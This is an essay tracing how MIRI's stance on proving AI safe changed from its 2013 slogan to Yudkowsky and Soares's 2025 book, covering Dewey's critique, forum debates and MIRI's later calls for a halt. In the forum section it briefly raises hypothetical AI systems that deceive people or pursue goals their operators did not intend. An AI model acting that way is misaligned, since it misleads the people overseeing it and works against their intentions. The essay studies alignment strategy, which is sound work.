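Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined this research in 2017. MIRI called it "highly reliable agent design". It aimed to describe in a complete and principled way how an ideal system should learn about the world, make decisions, handle mathematical uncertainty and reason about more powerful successors. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. The version he found most convincing was simple:

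1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. The right way forward is therefore to gain a deep understanding first.

This argument contains no reference to a proof of safety. Dewey agreed with much of it but doubted that the research would help. He put the chance that the research would significantly help to align advanced AI at about 20 per cent, assuming that it reached maturity and that people did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because other research might achieve the same result without it.

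Dewey knew of no case in which such a complete description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. His best example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them, but nobody seemed to have used it to correct a fault. He also gave weight to other experts' opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and they mostly thought the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

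His criticism is more serious than the accusation about proof, because it applies even if MIRI only ever wanted understanding. He thought MIRI's approach might succeed largely because advanced AI might not look much like the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, so his doubts now look better founded. Even so, he thought some of the work deserved support, partly because few others would do it and partly because he respected the people at MIRI who disagreed with him.

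Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, answered that he didn't expect the code of an AGI to have to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe" before it was worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or make it misbehave so obviously that its developers would know not to release it. He worried about early choices that seem minor but turn out to be very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this choice was still a major source of security holes.

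This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 slogan if "prove it correct" refers to the whole AI, but easier if it refers to a few central properties, as the footnote suggests. Either way, by 2017 MIRI's director no longer described proof as necessary for any chance of success.

### Irresponsible or doomed?

In 2019 a participant in another forum discussion tried to find out who still believed that powerful AI required "proof-level guarantees". He distinguished the claim that building powerful AI without such guarantees would be irresponsible, because the stakes are so high, from the claim that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without them. He was unsure about the first and rejected the second.

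If an unproved AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, most people would call it irresponsible to switch it on, even though it probably wouldn't kill everyone. The questioner had noticed that people sometimes agreed that catastrophe was nearly inevitable but, when he asked further, meant only that the risk was unacceptable. Some of the confusion about MIRI probably arose in the same way.

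Another participant searched LessWrong and Arbital for claims that catastrophe was nearly inevitable without proof. The closest match was Yudkowsky's 2012 line that doom is guaranteed if people try to get by with no proofs at all. The participant pointed out that the line concerns stable self-modification, which is much narrower and easier to formalise than the claim that running an AI will be beneficial. They hadn't found a serious proposal to prove the broader claim, and thought formalising it would be so error-prone that researchers might gain as much confidence by looking for flaws in the AI's design directly.

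One participant did accept the claim about near-inevitable catastrophe, but because he saw proofs as a sign of understanding, not because a proof would itself prevent catastrophe. He gave the example of a program that sorts a list. Once people know exactly what "sorted" means and have an idea for the program, proving that it works takes little extra effort. If they can't produce a proof, they probably haven't understood the problem. Similarly, he expected that once somebody worked out what it means for an AI system to be "aligned" with people's intentions, a team of experts could probably produce the proof within a year or two.

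The questioner doubted that "aligned" or "deceptive" would ever be defined as cleanly as "sorted". People can recognise a blatant lie without being able to classify every borderline case, so a test for blatant deception may be feasible although a proof that a system never deceives anyone is not. He also observed that people have good reasons to expect to catch a flight without proof that they will.

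His opponent replied that engineers can make a beam twice as strong as necessary, but nobody understands AI well enough to know which number to double to make it safer. This is a good argument for understanding AI, but a weaker one for proving it safe. Engineers knew how to strengthen beams long before anyone wrote machine-checked proofs, and they still rely mostly on calculation, measurement and experience.

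Some participants recalled that people around MIRI had once discussed formally verifying AI. One suspected that the idea had lost favour because AI was improving much faster than anyone's ability to prove things about it. Another, who cautioned that some people at MIRI might see it differently, treated proofs mainly as a means to technical insight. The discussion wasn't an official statement of MIRI's views, but hardly anyone in it defended an outcome proof, and even the strongest supporter of proofs valued them as evidence of something else.

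The old impression survived among people who knew the field well. In 2024 Abram Demski, who had long worked at MIRI, described its agent foundations programme roughly like this: human values are informal, only formal systems can have meaningful guarantees, and so researchers have to formalise values before they can prove an AI safe. A reader objected and quoted a passage about the problem MIRI thought should get nearly all of the effort, which was getting a very intelligent AI to do one modest thing, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells, without causing anything disruptive. According to the passage, developers who need a complete theory of ethics before the strawberry-maker is safe have made a catastrophic design mistake and should start again.

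Demski agreed that it was a good citation and wrote that he should have made it clearer that his description was "a caricature and not what anyone said at any point". His withdrawal is stronger evidence than the original description, because he could have defended it. The strawberry problem also differs from MIRI's early aim of giving an AI the right values for the whole future, because the problem requires no formal definition of human values.

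### How much of the research was logic?

The claim that MIRI's researchers worked mainly on logic is the easiest to confirm, if "logic" includes decision theory and related mathematics. In a 2021 discussion, a researcher complained that MIRI had put people off the field by showing contempt for experiments and doing only decision theory and logic. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to this wording but agreed that MIRI used to put almost all of its research effort into the kind of work Dewey had examined.

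Another participant listed the work by MIRI that outsiders could see. The public results included logical induction, methods for reasoning about successors, a new decision theory and several mathematical frameworks for describing agents. MIRI also once had a machine learning agenda, but it gave this low priority and the people working on it left. The participant knew only that a further, unpublished project employed Haskell programmers. Since that project was secret, outsiders can't judge what part proofs played in it.

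Bensinger said that MIRI didn't object to experiments in general, but thought people could learn little about AGI from most of the experiments they ran. Sometimes MIRI was already confident of the result, and sometimes it had specific reasons to expect the result wouldn't apply to a far more capable system. MIRI had more confidence than most researchers in what people can work out from first principles.

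All this makes MIRI's research unusually mathematical, but mathematical research isn't the same as a plan to prove an AI safe. The theorem about logical induction, for example, doesn't show that any AI is safe, and nobody at MIRI presented it that way. A newsletter on alignment research blurred this difference when it reported one researcher's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the problem was as hard as "a caricature of" MIRI suggested, meaning that any design not based on mathematical principles would be unsafe. A reader then asked whether MIRI really believed that an AGI without a formal proof would cause human extinction. But a design can be based on mathematical principles without a proof that it is safe, and most bridges are designed this way.

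### New plans in 2020 and 2024

MIRI's strategy changed more than its view of what proofs can guarantee did. In its early years it hoped to build a Friendly AI itself, though people who know it well disagree about how central this was. One has written that the Singularity Institute planned to build and release an AI that would reshape the world for the better. Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, remembered its aims as making technical progress on alignment, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Each account may be right about a different period. Proof could have had a direct role in an AI that MIRI built, but it matters much less to a plan to build a field or advise governments.

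In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, most of it unpublished, had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. In January 2024 it put policy and communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced AI.

An international halt needs treaties, inspections and public support, none of which depends on a theorem about AI. Two outside summaries show how much MIRI's argument had changed. Goertzel's, from 2010, ends with a claim about AI that isn't provably Friendly. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* reduces the later argument to three steps: people will develop AI that is better than humans and pursues goals autonomously, its goals won't match human goals closely enough, and the result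 will be some kind of doom. It adds that the argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. The argument doesn't depend on proofs or rewrites either, although someone who accepts the second step presumably thinks that nobody yet has a reliable way to make the goals match.

So MIRI's present strategy doesn't rely on proof. Yudkowsky and Soares have directly rejected the objection that MIRI still demands proof of safety, only later, as the condition for lifting the halt.

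### The slogan of 2013 and the answer of 2025

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They aren't asking humanity to wait for a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good, "or anything like that", and they think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. They argue that a proof describes a model, which may be wrong about the world, and give the rowhammer attack on computer memory as an example.

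This agrees with what MIRI wrote in 2013 about outcome proofs. Muehlhauser said then that no one could be completely certain that an AGI was friendly, and Yudkowsky and Soares say no one can prove how it will behave in the real world. Their reasons differ slightly. Muehlhauser stressed mistakes in the definition of friendliness and in the proof, while Yudkowsky and Soares stress mistakes about physics in the supplement. Goertzel made the point about physics in 2010, as an objection to the institute.

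Both texts also claim that AI will go badly by default. In 2013 MIRI thought an AI would fail unless its designers proved it correct. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers "grow" AI, which leaves it with drives only loosely related to what its operators intended. They add that people who rush ahead with their present knowledge will predictably die.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 writing has no counterpart to the second half of the slogan, that an AI without a proof definitely won't work. They write that knowledge and ability are missing, which is closer to the "formal understanding" of 2015 than to "prove it correct". They also write that a proof of good outcomes, if it were possible, would probably not be worth what it would take to get, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

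Someone could believe both the slogan and the answer. The answer is about a proof that a superintelligence will be good, while the slogan, read with its footnotes, is about proofs of an AI's internal structure. It is consistent to think that nobody can prove a superintelligence will be good, and that an AI still has no chance unless its designers can prove something about how it rewrites itself. The supplement neither repeats nor withdraws that view. The words "or anything like that" suggest that its authors no longer require any proof, but they may have meant only proofs of good behaviour.

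The texts also had different purposes. In 2013 MIRI was explaining to potential supporters and researchers why it studied logic, and had reason to emphasise what proofs could contribute. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to persuade the public to stop a technology. Demanding proof would have made their case easy to dismiss, because a reader could reply that nobody proves cars or medicines safe. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, whose passengers don't need proof that the seatbelts are sound before they decide to brake.

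The comparison works only if the danger is as large as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Someone who thinks the car is just driving fast on an ordinary road will want to know what evidence would justify continuing. In 2013 MIRI gave at least part of an answer by naming proof as a minimum condition for an AI to have any chance. The 2025 answer drops that condition and gives no figure for how much risk would be justified.
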